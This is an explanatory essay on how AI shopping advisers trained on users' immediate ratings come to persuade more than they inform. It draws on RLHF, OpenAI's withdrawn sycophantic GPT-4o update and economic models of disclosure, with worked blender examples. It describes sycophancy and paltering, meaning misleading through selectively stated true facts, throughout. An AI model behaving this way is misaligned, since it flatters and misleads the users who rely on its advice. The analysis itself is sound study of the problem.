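# Persuasion and overconfidence in AI advisers trained to maximise user-perceived helpfulness

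## How an AI adviser comes to be rewarded for seeming helpful

An AI adviser is a chatbot that people consult before they make a decision, such as which product to buy or whether to leave a job. Companies build these advisers from large language models, which are programs that produce text, and then train them further on judgements of the quality of their answers. People usually make those judgements after reading an answer but before experiencing its consequences. Researchers in economics and machine learning study how this timing affects the advice, particularly whether it produces advisers that persuade well but inform badly.

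Amazon suggests "Does this blender crush ice?" as a sample question for its shopping assistant, which it called Rufus until May 2026 and now calls Alexa for Shopping. More than 250 million customers used the assistant in a single year. Suppose a shopper asks a shop's assistant this question, and it replies that the blender handles ice with ease. She likes the answer, gives it a thumbs-up (a rating that Amazon invites) and orders the blender. She first tries it on ice ten days later, so the shop logs her rating long before she can check the answer.

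Perceived helpfulness is how much better off the shopper expects to be, judged when she reads the answer, whereas realised welfare is how well her decision turns out for her. If the blender crushes ice, the two agree, and a thumbs-up is a reliable sign of a good answer. They differ when the answer raises an expectation that the product cannot meet.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, a study of simulated shoppers and chatbots, give each quantity its own measure. A satisfaction rating from 1 to 5 records what the shopper thinks of the service. A separate utility score is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys something that lacks the feature she needed. If the product does have the feature, the score is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price she paid, so paying $100 where $80 would have done scores 0.8. Their formal version of the distinction is short. Write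 z for the user's state of mind after the conversation, s for the state of the world and U for the utility she ends up with:

- foresight value = the average of U(s, z), with s drawn from the user's own beliefs given z
- hindsight value = the average of U(s, z), with s drawn from an estimate that the conversation has not touched

In both, the user acts on what she now believes. But the foresight value also uses those beliefs, which the adviser has just helped shape, to predict how the action will turn out.

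*Are you the customer, or the product?*, written for a general audience by the AI safety organisation LawZero, explains why companies mostly collect users' reactions. These are cheap to gather, while checking whether an answer was true or helped the user is slow and expensive. LawZero advises people to judge a chatbot by whether their decision still looks right a month later. A shop could do some of this checking itself. Amazon's assistant also handles returns, for example, so the company has at least a rough record of which purchases went wrong.

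### From ratings to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such judgements to shape a model's behaviour. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the version that later work treats as standard, which they used to build OpenAI's InstructGPT models. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same prompt, using prompts from a set of about 33,000. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. In the last step, the language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call this last step a policy update, where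 the policy is the model's rule for choosing what to write.

The reward model usually learns through a formula known as Bradley–Terry. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%. Training sets the scores to make the raters' choices as likely as possible under the formula. The formula doesn't include the raters' reasons, so if raters tend to prefer a reassuring tone, reassurance raises an answer's score whether or not the answer is right.

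Rewarding approval does not necessarily damage accuracy. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on a test of common misconceptions. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But a contractor can check a summary against the supplied text. We should expect approval and accuracy to diverge when the rater has no way to check the answer, as with the shopper who cannot look inside the blender.

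RLHF is now only one stage of training. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it between imitation of good answers and a newer stage that rewards answers a program can verify, as in mathematics. Programs can rarely verify product advice, so models learn to give it mostly through RLHF. For the most popular models, the people who supply the preferences are still largely professional annotators, and Lambert notes that AI models now supply some of the judgements too. Annotators often judge answers to questions they didn't ask, and they never act on those answers.

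Users' ratings enter training by two routes, one of which is directly, as part of the reward. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it combines several reward signals, including whether answers are correct and whether users like them, and that their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become markedly sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and flattered users more than the facts warranted. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed this to having "focused too much on short-term feedback".

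Meta has described a similar scheme in more detail. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one, so they assembled a million examples in which hearts made up 10%, and trained a reward model to predict the probability of a heart. They combined it with two reward models trained on annotators' judgements, one for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and one for safety (weight 0.3), and gave the heart model a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 in different runs. They chose hearts partly because a user whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is evidence that hearts reflect how much users like the chatbot, but it doesn't show whether the advice worked, and the paper does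 not claim to optimise users' true satisfaction.

A company that keeps user ratings out of the reward could still select for them when it chooses which model to release. OpenAI tries candidate models on a small number of users and compares the models' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and usage. Han and colleagues found that the average score from their heart predictor had a correlation of 0.95 with the live rate of hearts across ten versions of the model, and they recommend the predictor as one of several checks before release.

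Ratings are noisy, as well as being given before the outcome is known. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, identical content received scores across the entire scale. Averaging over millions of ratings reduces this random scatter, but it doesn't remove the error from rating too early, because that error pushes every hopeful shopper's rating in the same direction.

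### Beliefs, payoffs and equilibrium

Models of this arrangement use a few ideas from economics, most of which the blender example can illustrate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four in ten blenders at this price crush ice. That 40% is the shopper's prior, the probability she assigns before anyone advises her. A blender that works is worth 30 more to her than its price, and one that fails leaves her 30 worse off. Her expected utility from buying is the average of these payoffs weighted by their probabilities, 0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 30 = −6. Not buying gives her 0, so she does not buy.

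Now the assistant answers yes. She believes that it answers yes for 90% of the blenders that crush ice and for 20% of those that do not. Her posterior, the probability after hearing the answer, is then

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 75%.

Buying now has an expected utility of 0.75 × 30 − 0.25 × 30 = 15. She would otherwise have had 0, so the perceived helpfulness of the answer is 15. If she is right about the assistant, shoppers who follow a yes do gain 15 on average, although one in four of them gets a bad blender. If the assistant instead answers yes for every blender in the shop, she still expects to gain 15 and is just as pleased with the answer, but the average buyer loses 6.

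A shopper who found out that the assistant always answers yes would stop listening to it. The models therefore use the idea of an equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies, one for the adviser and one for the user, in which neither gains by changing alone. If the assistant always answers yes and the shopper believes it, their strategies are not an equilibrium, because she could avoid an average loss of 6 by ignoring it.

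Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, work through a case in which the adjustment is less obvious. A professor writes a reference for a student who is equally likely to be strong or typical. An enthusiastic letter costs the professor 4 in effort. The professor gains 10 if an employer hires a strong student and 6 if the employer hires a typical one; the employer gains 1 from a strong hire and loses 2 from a typical one. In one equilibrium the professor writes enthusiastically for every strong student and for half of the typical ones, and the employer hires on two-thirds of enthusiastic letters. Given such a letter, the chance that the student is strong is 2/3, so hiring is worth 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2 = 0 and the employer has no reason to hire more often or less. Writing enthusiastically for a typical student is worth 6 × 2/3 − 4 = 0, so the professor has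 no reason to change either. (There is also an equilibrium in which the employer ignores letters and the professor never bothers to write a good one. Economists call it babbling.)

Then the professor gets an AI tool that cuts the effort of writing an enthusiastic letter from 4 to 1. The employer knows this and now hires on only one enthusiastic letter in six, so the professor's expected payoff falls from 4/3 to 1/3. The tool did what the professor wanted but left the professor worse off, because readers give less weight to letters that take little effort to write. Any evaluation of an adviser can go wrong in the same way if it assumes that the other side won't change its behaviour.

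### The adviser as an economic agent

In the letter example the AI is only a cheaper way of doing something. The main proposal of Immorlica and colleagues is to give the AI a payoff of its own. With a single user the model runs like this. Chance picks a state ω, the facts that matter to the decision, from a distribution that everyone knows. The adviser learns something about ω that the user does not know; in the cases of most interest here it knows ω outright. The user writes first, the two exchange messages, and the user can stop at any point. The record of their messages is the transcript τ, and producing it may cost the user some time or money, c(τ). Finally the user chooses an action a. The payoffs are

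- for the user: u(a, ω) − c(τ)
- for the adviser: v(τ, ω)

The action a does not appear in the second line. The adviser's payoff is settled once the conversation ends, so it does not depend on whether the shopper buys the blender or what happens when she puts ice in it. The payoff may include a prediction of how well the user will do, but not how well she actually does. Perceived helpfulness fits this description, unlike realised welfare.

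Economists have mostly treated AI as a technology that lowers costs or supplies signals. Immorlica and colleagues argue that a chatbot also has the features that define an agent in economic theory. It has an information set, which may be much richer than the user's, and a range of possible actions, which are all the replies it could write. Training also leaves it behaving as though it were maximising an objective, which need not match what the user wants and is not under the user's direct control. They grant that human metaphors can mislead, and they assume that the adviser can only send messages and that the user can veto every act that matters. The older view of AI as a technology is then a special case in which the agent has trivial preferences.

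The weak point is the inference that the adviser maximises v because training rewarded v. RLHF pushes an AI towards higher reward, but it does not guarantee that the AI reaches the maximum or behaves the same way on questions unlike those in training. It seems safest to read v as a description of what training selects for. On that reading, the theoretical model predicts which way advice will drift more reliably than how far.

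Leaving outcomes out of the adviser's reward now looks more like a choice by the developer than a limit of the technology. Immorlica and colleagues argue that the adviser's payoff cannot depend on outcomes because a deployed chatbot typically sees only its conversations. That was a fair description in 2024, but Amazon's assistant now remembers what customers have bought and can place orders itself, which customers have 24 hours to cancel. The model still applies because the customer can still veto the purchase.

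A payoff that depends only on the transcript and the state need not harm the user. In another of their examples, a user must choose between two styles of email, each equally likely to be the right one. The right style is worth 5 and the wrong one −10. Careful thought reveals the answer but reduces her payoff by 4, leaving her with 1. The AI has a signal that is right 90% of the time, and asking for it reduces her payoff by 1. The AI receives 1 for a correct report and 0 otherwise, so its best policy is to report its signal honestly. If the user relies on the report, her expected payoff is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 2.5, which is higher than if she had thought carefully, even though she picks the wrong style more often.

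This adviser is trustworthy because its payoff compares the report with the truth, a comparison that only someone who knows the truth can make. The shopper does not know ω when she rates the answer, so her rating can depend only on what the transcript leads her to believe. Banning false statements is not enough to fix this. In the paper's example of a product with two features, even a fully rational user gains nothing from an adviser that states only true facts.

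### Three older arrangements

Economists modelled advisers with their own interests long before chatbots existed. *Of Models and Tin Men* (Phelps and Ranson, 2023) summarises the principal–agent problem as one in which one party acts for another while knowing more and wanting something different. In delegation models, the agent cares about which action the principal takes, as when a purchasing officer prefers expensive blenders. The principal can restrict the options or commit in advance to how she will use the advice. In contract models, the agent cares about pay and effort, and the principal ties pay to results. An AI adviser is closer to the agent in a contract model because it has no stake in the outcome, but the user has no wage to offer it. Instead, the developer writes a reward function that takes the place of the wage.

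Cheap talk is communication through messages that are free to send and that the listener cannot verify. The sender knows the state of the world and cares which action the listener takes, while the listener wants an action that suits that state. How much the listener can learn depends on how closely their interests agree. A salesman on commission would recommend every blender, so a sensible shopper ignores him and, with the numbers above, does not buy. An AI adviser's messages may be as free to send and as hard to check. But the adviser earns no commission, and its reward can depend directly on the wording of its answer, whereas in cheap talk the wording affects the sender only through what the listener then does.

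In Bayesian persuasion the sender also cares what the receiver does, but commits beforehand to a rule for what to disclose, and the receiver knows the rule. Suppose 40% of a shop's blenders crush ice, and the shop commits to recommending all of those and two-thirds of the rest. A recommended blender then works with probability 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.4) = 50%, just enough for the shopper to be willing to buy. The shop recommends 80% of its blenders, and she gains nothing on average. A trained chatbot resembles this sender in that training fixes its rule before any user arrives, but users do not see the rule. Immorlica and colleagues say that their adviser has no incentive to persuade, because it has no stake in what the user does. An adviser rewarded for how much better off the user expects to be has no stake in the action itself either, but it gains from raising her expectations, and a shopper with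 high expectations buys the blender.

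## True facts that leave the user no better off

An adviser that gains by raising a shopper's expectations can leave her no better off even if it cannot lie. Immorlica and colleagues examine this case in an appendix, using an example in which a shopper chooses between two products. Product A is always worth 0 to her. Product B has two possible features, which the paper leaves abstract. For illustration, B could be a blender, and the features could be that it crushes ice and that it runs quietly. Each feature is present half the time, independently of the other, so the four possible blenders are equally likely. B is worth 2 to the shopper if it has both features and −1 otherwise. Without advice she chooses A, because B is worth 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.25 on average.

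The adviser knows both features but may state only one of them. Immorlica and colleagues justify this limit by the length of a conversation, since no adviser can pass on everything it knows. A false statement earns the adviser minus infinity, which rules out lying. (They note that a reward for perceived helpfulness could also encourage an AI to make things up, but they leave that out of the example.)

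A true statement earns the gain that a credulous user would expect from it. A credulous user treats each stated fact as if the adviser had picked it at random. If she hears that the blender crushes ice, she still thinks it has a 50% chance of being quiet, so she values it at 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. She switches from A to B and expects to be 0.5 better off. If she hears that the blender lacks a feature, she stays with A and expects no gain. The adviser therefore states a good feature whenever there is one:

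| Crushes ice | Quiet | B is worth | The adviser states | Its reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 2 | either good feature | 0.5 |
| yes | no | −1 | that it crushes ice | 0.5 |
| no | yes | −1 | that it is quiet | 0.5 |
| no | no | −1 | either flaw | 0 |

The credulous user buys in the first three cases. She gains 2 in one and loses 1 in each of the other two, so on average she gains nothing from the advice.

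A sophisticated user knows how the adviser earns its reward and allows for what it leaves out. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, illustrate this with an election among ten voters. Someone who knows how all ten will vote tells you that three of them support candidate A. In a friendly conversation, you take the three as typical and expect A to win. If the speaker is campaigning for A, you suspect he searched for three supporters, so the same fact is only weak evidence that A will win.

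The sophisticated shopper reasons in the second way. When she hears that the blender crushes ice, she can conclude only that it does not have both flaws. The chance that it has both features is then 1/3, and buying it is worth 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0. She gains nothing whether she buys it or not, even though every statement she hears is true and she understands the adviser perfectly.

Even within the one-feature limit, a different adviser could give ideal advice by stating a flaw whenever there is one. A stated good feature would then mean that the blender has no flaws, so the shopper would buy only the blenders worth 2. She would gain 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 on average, as much as if she knew both features. An adviser that picks a feature at random states a good one half the time. Buying is then worth 0.5 on average, so her average gain over all blenders is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

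The present author also calculated what a credulous user would expect from each of the three advisers, averaged over the four blenders:

| Adviser's rule | Gain she expects | Gain she gets |
|---|---|---|
| State a good feature whenever there is one | 0.375 | 0 |
| Pick a feature at random | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| State a flaw whenever there is one | 0.125 | 0.5 |

Her expectations rank the three advisers in the reverse of the correct order. A company that compared them by asking users how helpful the answers seemed would release the one that leaves users no better off.

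### How much depends on the chosen numbers

I derived several variants of the example to test how robust the result is. One changes how the adviser breaks a tie. If the blender has both features, the adviser earns 0.5 whichever it mentions, and the calculation for the sophisticated user assumes that it mentions each half the time. In the variant, it mentions the ice with probability p.

She hears about the ice whenever the blender crushes ice but is noisy, and with probability p when it has both features. Buying after this message therefore contributes 0.25 × (2p − 1) to her average payoff. Buying after she hears that the blender is quiet contributes 0.25 × (2(1 − p) − 1), which equals 0.25 × (1 − 2p). Unless both are zero, one is positive and the other negative, and she buys only after the message that makes it positive. Her average gain is

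|2p − 1| / 4.

This is 0 at p = 0.5, as in the paper, and rises to 0.25 if the adviser always mentions the same feature in a tie. If the adviser always prefers to mention the ice, a shopper who hears only about the quietness can infer that the blender does not crush ice. The paper's result of 0 is therefore the worst case for a sophisticated user. A trained model probably favours one feature, since nothing in the reward makes it split ties evenly, but the shopper has to know about this habit to benefit from it. A credulous user gains nothing at any value of p.

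The zero also depends on the payoffs. Let the blender with both features be worth g instead of 2. As long as g lies between 1 and 3, a shopper without advice chooses A and a credulous shopper buys after hearing of one good feature. She then buys three blenders out of four, and her average gain is

(g − 2 × 1) / 4.

If g is 1.5, the credulous shopper loses 0.125 on average. She expects to gain 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 each time she hears about a good feature, but she would have been better off with no adviser. A sophisticated shopper would see that buying is worth 1/3 × 1.5 − 2/3 × 1, or about −0.17, and would ignore the advice. If g is 2.5, both shoppers gain 0.125, compared with the 0.625 that an adviser serving them would provide. The paper's value of 2 is exactly the point below which the advice harms a credulous shopper and above which it helps her a little. The more robust finding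 is that the adviser provides much less benefit than it could.

### Room for every fact

Real chatbots can state more than one feature. In another variant (also the present author's), the adviser may state one feature, both or neither, and a blender with both is again worth 2. If the blender has both features, the adviser states both, because the shopper is then certain of a gain of 2. If it has only one, the adviser mentions only the good feature, because mentioning the flaw would reduce the reward from 0.5 to 0.

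Without the limit on length, a sophisticated user learns whether the blender has each feature. If the adviser praises the ice-crushing and does not mention noise, she knows that the blender is noisy, because if it were quiet, the adviser would have earned more by saying so. She buys only when she hears about both features, and gains 0.5. The credulous user hears the same messages but still thinks an unmentioned feature is 50% likely. She buys the same three blenders as before and still gains (2 − 1 − 1)/4 = 0.

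The sophisticated user's inference from silence is the central idea of disclosure theory, which studies senders who can prove what they say but may choose what to reveal. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the main result in 1981. As *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) puts it, a sender who can prove any true claim ends up revealing everything. Economists call this process unravelling. Suppose blenders score from 1 to 5 for quietness. The seller of a 5 states its score, so buyers assume that an unstated score is at most 4. The seller of a 4 then does better by stating it too, and so on down the scale until only the 1 goes unstated. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) concludes that buyers expect any product information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

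In that theory, the seller reveals its scores because buyers are sceptical. The adviser in the two-feature variant reveals everything to a sophisticated user because it states every good fact it has, even though its reward assumes a credulous user. This suggests that a few sceptical users could read a chatbot accurately even if all the raters used in its training were trusting.

Unravelling depends on conditions that often fail, and the failure of one of them explains the original example. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) notes that the argument fails if some senders have no message that distinguishes them from all the others. An adviser that can state only one fact is in this position when its blender both crushes ice and runs quietly. It can mention either feature, but the adviser of a blender with only that feature could say the same.

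*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) lists two further exceptions. First, if disclosure is costly, senders with middling news also stay silent, so the receiver can no longer infer from silence that the news is the worst possible. A chatbot pays no fee to state a fact, but longer answers use up the reader's patience, which may have a similar effect. Second, if the receiver is unsure whether the sender has the information, the receiver can't rule out that the sender is silent out of ignorance.

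This second doubt is realistic for product advice. Suppose the adviser always knows whether a blender crushes ice but has noise data for only a fraction k of blenders, and is free to state everything it knows. The present author calculates that if a sophisticated user hears only that the blender crushes ice, buying is worth (1 − 2k)/(2 − k) to her. She gives the adviser the benefit of the doubt and buys if it has noise data for fewer than half of the blenders, but not if it has data for more than half. Her average gain is the larger of 0.25 and k/2. At k = 0.8 she therefore gains 0.4 on average, but misses some good blenders because the adviser has no noise data for them.

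A seller can also withhold facts when the buyer has only a few possible actions. As *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) explains, unravelling relies on better news producing a better response, and a buyer who can only buy or not buy may respond identically to good and excellent news. Suppose a commissioned salesman is selling a blender worth 2.5 with both features. He could mention one good feature whenever there is at least one, and never mention two. A sophisticated shopper would still buy, since buying is worth 1/3 × 2.5 − 2/3 × 1, or about 0.17, so the salesman would have no reason to say more. An adviser rewarded for perceived helpfulness, measured as the user's expected gain, would be more informative, because stating both features raises its reward to 2.5. (This comparison is the present author's.)

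### How much a careful user can recover

Collecting ratings only from sophisticated users does not make the adviser honest when it can mention only one feature. Suppose the adviser did state a flaw whenever there was one. A sophisticated rater would then infer from any stated good feature that the blender was perfect, and expect a gain of 2. An adviser facing a noisy blender that crushes ice could therefore earn 2 instead of 0 by saying that it crushes ice. Honest advice is not an equilibrium because the rater's trust makes misleading her four times as profitable as misleading a credulous rater.

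The present author worked out which equilibria do exist with a sophisticated rater. In one, the adviser splits ties evenly, and mentioning a good feature earns it no reward because the rater no longer believes the claim. This equilibrium is fragile. If the adviser mentions the ice slightly more often in a tie, the ice becomes the more credible message and earns more reward, which pushes the adviser further in that direction until it always mentions the ice in a tie. In a mirror-image equilibrium, it always mentions the quietness. In either case the user gains 0.25, half of what an honest adviser would provide.

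The adviser also does worse than it would if it could commit to honesty. A sophisticated rater's expectations are right on average, so an adviser with that commitment would earn an average of 0.5, against 0 or 0.25 in equilibrium. Commitment usually has a different effect in models of persuasion. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion*, a prosecutor uses it to get more convictions than the evidence warrants. A sender rewarded for a sophisticated listener's expected gain would instead use it to tell her as much as possible. Ordinary training probably does not supply this commitment, because each update rewards whatever raters like given their current beliefs, and mentioning the ice scores well until those beliefs adjust.

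*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) shows why there is a limit to what careful reading can recover. In the paper's model, a speaker always wants the listener to accept a request, but the listener should accept it only in some cases. In one example, an employer wants to hire a worker who performed well in both of two previous jobs, but has time to contact only one former employer. The blender problem has the same structure. Suppose one worker did well in both jobs, another only in the first, and a third only in the second. The paper proves that, whatever rule the employer adopts, the probabilities of a wrong decision about these three workers add up to at least 1.

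The reason is that one of the other two workers can also offer any evidence the best worker can. If the employer accepts that evidence, a worker with one bad job can use it as well; if not, the best worker misses out. The blender case needs weights, because the shopper loses 2 by missing a perfect blender and 1 by buying a flawed one. She satisfies the constraint with the smallest loss by making one mistake of the second kind, which occurs with probability 0.25. So no reading rule can bring her gain above 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 against a speaker who always wants the sale (again the present author's calculation). She can get the rest of the value only if the adviser's incentives change.

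One rule that reaches this ceiling is to count only the ice and ignore anything the adviser says about noise. The later paper by Glazer and Rubinstein shows that good rules often ignore true and relevant facts like this one. In their example, five independent facts are each equally likely to favour the speaker, who may present two favourable ones, and the listener should accept if at least three are favourable. If any two facts persuade him, he errs in 10 of the 32 possible cases. The best rule divides the facts into a group of three and a group of two, and accepts only two facts from the same group. He then errs in only 4 cases, because a speaker with three favourable facts can always find two in one group, while a speaker with only two often cannot.

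Taking statements at face value can also make a listener too suspicious. In another example, a television producer wants a guest with firm views. Of the candidates, 20% are hawks, 20% are doves, 30% can pretend to be either and 30% can't express either view. When a candidate sounds like a dove, a producer who considers only who could have said this compares the 20% who are doves with the 30% who can pretend, and turns him down. He turns down hawks for the same reason, so he wrongly rejects 40% of candidates. If he invited everyone who expressed a view, he would be wrong about only the 30% who pretend. Inviting a candidate who sounds like a dove is sensible because, if the pretenders split evenly between the two roles, he is a dove with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.15) = 4/7.

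These rules work on a speaker who cares about the listener's decision. If a shopper buys only when she hears about the ice, a salesman has a reason to mention the ice whenever he truthfully can. An adviser trained on ratings from other, credulous users has no such reason, because its reward is the same whether or not she buys. Her rule can affect the adviser's behaviour only if users who follow it also supply the ratings.

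Another remedy is to limit the speaker's choice of facts. Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, show that such limits can make disclosures more informative and so improve decisions. In the blender example, a rule that the adviser must always report on the ice would raise the shopper's gain from 0 to 0.25, even if she is credulous. She can impose the rule herself by asking whether the blender crushes ice, provided that the adviser answers. But the rule would also stop an honest adviser from warning her about the noise, reducing that adviser's value from 0.5 to 0.25, so whether to restrict an adviser depends on how much one trusts it to choose the facts.

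Sophisticated reading is also harder in practice than in these models. *Selected Facts* finds that a sender who chooses which facts to present does not always pick the strongest one, so a receiver has to allow for the possibility that she is understating her case. In *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion*, Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues (2026) study listeners who must work out the speaker's agenda as they go along. The title refers to a historian's rule for reading Assyrian royal annals, which is to ask what is the least the king could have done that would let him make the claim. A shopper who applied this rule to a blender that "crushes ice" would assume that it does so noisily. The rule is a useful corrective, but a shopper who always assumed the least would never buy a blender on the strength of one fact. She also needs to judge how likely the blender is to be better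 than that, which requires some idea of what the adviser's training rewarded. Conradie and colleagues suggest applying their framework to sycophantic AI systems, which may conceal or misrepresent their aims.

### Conditions for the distortion

The harm in these examples arises because the adviser earns its reward when the user reads the answer, it can choose which facts to state, and either it has room for only some of them or the user is credulous. If the reward depended on the outcome instead, the adviser would lose 1 whenever it mentioned the ice on a noisy blender and a credulous user bought it, so it would mention the noise. If it had to state both features, either kind of user would gain 0.5. If it were allowed but not required to state both, a sophisticated user would still gain 0.5, provided she knew that it was fully informed.

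Chatbots trained on users' immediate ratings clearly meet the first two conditions. The last is a matter of degree. A product page may hold hundreds of facts and reviews, and an answer can include perhaps a dozen of them. How far people allow for the rest is an empirical question. The example shows only why a reward of this kind would favour paltering, which is misleading someone with literally true statements. Researchers have since measured paltering in trained chatbots.

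### Is the adviser trying to persuade?

Immorlica and colleagues write that their adviser has "no temptation to persuade". This correctly describes its payoff, since the adviser in the example earns 0.5 for mentioning the ice even if the shopper then walks away. But a salesman paid by the sale would treat a credulous shopper the same way. He too would mention a good feature whenever there was one, and would have nothing useful to say about a blender with two flaws.

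The reward formula explains the resemblance. It compares the choice that looks best after the advice with the choice the user would have made without it, and the reward is zero if the two are the same. The reward is therefore positive only if the message would give a credulous user a reason to change her mind. Immorlica and colleagues suggest elsewhere in the paper that such a formula may over-reward an adviser for being convincing or for proposing a new course of action. Their remark about temptation is best read as a claim about the adviser's motive, not about how its messages affect the user.

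The adviser and the salesman behave differently if the shopper already plans to buy. In a variant by the present author, a blender with both features is worth 4, so she would buy B without any advice and gain 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 on average. Mentioning good features now brings the adviser no reward, because they only confirm her plan. Mentioning a flaw saves her from an expected loss of 1 and brings a reward of 1, so the adviser states a flaw whenever there is one, while the salesman would still praise how the blender handles ice. The adviser's advice is ideal, and it raises her average payoff to 1 even if she is credulous. All three conditions for distortion hold here, yet the advice does not harm her, because the facts that change her mind are also the facts she needs.

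The two need not match when she starts out intending to buy. Suppose a blender is worth 1 if it has at least one of the features and −2 if it has neither. Without advice, she would again buy, for an average of 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25. On hearing of one flaw, a credulous shopper values the blender at 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so she chooses A and believes the adviser has saved her 0.5. The adviser therefore mentions a flaw whenever it can, and talks her out of two good blenders for every bad one. She forgoes 1 on each good blender and avoids a loss of 2 on the bad one, so she ends up no better off than without advice.

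## How a small gap between reward and welfare changes the equilibrium

The adviser's reward in the two-feature example depended only on perceived helpfulness. Developers usually mix that signal with others, including checks on whether an answer is right, so a real adviser's reward may be closer to the user's welfare. In some models, a nearly aligned adviser is nearly as good as a fully aligned one, and the user's loss shrinks gradually as the gap closes. In others, she loses nothing until the gap reaches a threshold, and then most or all of the benefit of the advice disappears at once. The same small gap can also be compatible with both excellent and useless advice.

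The standard model of gradual loss comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. It is a model of cheap talk, so the adviser can lie, unlike the sellers in disclosure theory. Most theories of direct communication make one of these two assumptions, according to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. In the best-known version of the model, the state ω is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The user chooses a number a and loses (a − ω)². The adviser loses (a − ω − b)², so it would like her to choose ω + b. Economists call b the adviser's bias.

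Suppose a shopper asks how much more she should spend on a blender than the cheapest one costs, and the right answer is between $0 and $100. A state of 0.4 then means $40, and a bias of 0.04 means that the adviser prefers her to spend $4 more than she should. This adviser's payoff depends on what she does, unlike that of an adviser rewarded on the transcript, but the model still gives a first idea of what happens when a reward slightly favours expensive blenders.

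In equilibrium, the adviser cannot convey the exact answer. If the shopper took each figure at face value, the adviser would say $44 when the right answer was $40. She would learn to subtract $4, and the adviser would then say $48. Only vaguer messages are stable. In the most informative equilibrium, the adviser reports which of four ranges contains the right answer: $0–1, $1–18, $18–51 or $51–100. The shopper then spends the midpoint of that range, which is $34.50 for the third range and $75.50 for the fourth.

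These reports are credible because exaggerating would now make her spend more than the adviser wants. If the right answer is $40, the adviser wants her to spend $44. Reporting the true range leads her to spend $9.50 less than that, while reporting the top range would lead her to spend $31.50 more, so the adviser tells the truth.

Each range is wider than the one below it by 4b, or $16 here. If the right answer lies exactly on the boundary between a range of width w and a higher one of width w′, the adviser must be indifferent between the two reports, which lead the shopper to spend w/2 below the boundary or w′/2 above it. The adviser wants her to spend b above the boundary, so w/2 + b = w′/2 − b, which gives w′ = w + 4b. Low recommendations are therefore more precise than high ones, which makes sense when the shopper suspects the adviser of pushing her to spend more.

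### The cost of a small bias

The widths have to add up to 1, so N ranges fit only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. With the largest N that fits, the user's average loss is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

| Bias b | Ranges | User's loss with advice | User's loss if the adviser decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.0263 | 0.0064 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 | 0.0144 |
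| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |

A user without advice chooses 0.5 and loses 0.0833 on average. If the adviser's bias is 0.25 or more, only one range fits, so the adviser tells her nothing and her average loss is still 0.0833. With a bias of 0.01, the advice removes 96% of that loss. In the blender example, this reduces the shopper's typical error (the square root of her average squared error) from about $29 to about $6.

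Her loss is small but still 33 times what the bias alone would cause. If the adviser bought the blender for her, she would spend $1 too much, whereas its advice leaves her with a typical error of $6. Nearly all of her loss comes from the vagueness that makes the adviser credible.

By this report's calculations, when the bias b is small, the number of ranges is about 1/√(2b) and the loss with advice is about b/3, compared with b² if the adviser decides. Halving the bias therefore halves the loss with advice but divides the loss when the adviser decides by four. *Strategic communication with a small conflict of interest* (Dilme, 2022) approximates the equilibrium for small biases in a more general setting, where the bias can vary with the state and some states are more likely than others. Both features affect how precisely the adviser communicates each state.

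By the same formula, the user would do better to hand over the decision than to ask for advice whenever the bias is below about 0.29. Shoppers already have this option with Amazon's assistant, which can place orders. Handing over the decision is sensible only if they know that the bias is small. With a bias of 0.5, it would give the user a loss of 0.25, three times the loss from having no adviser.

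### Honest up to a threshold

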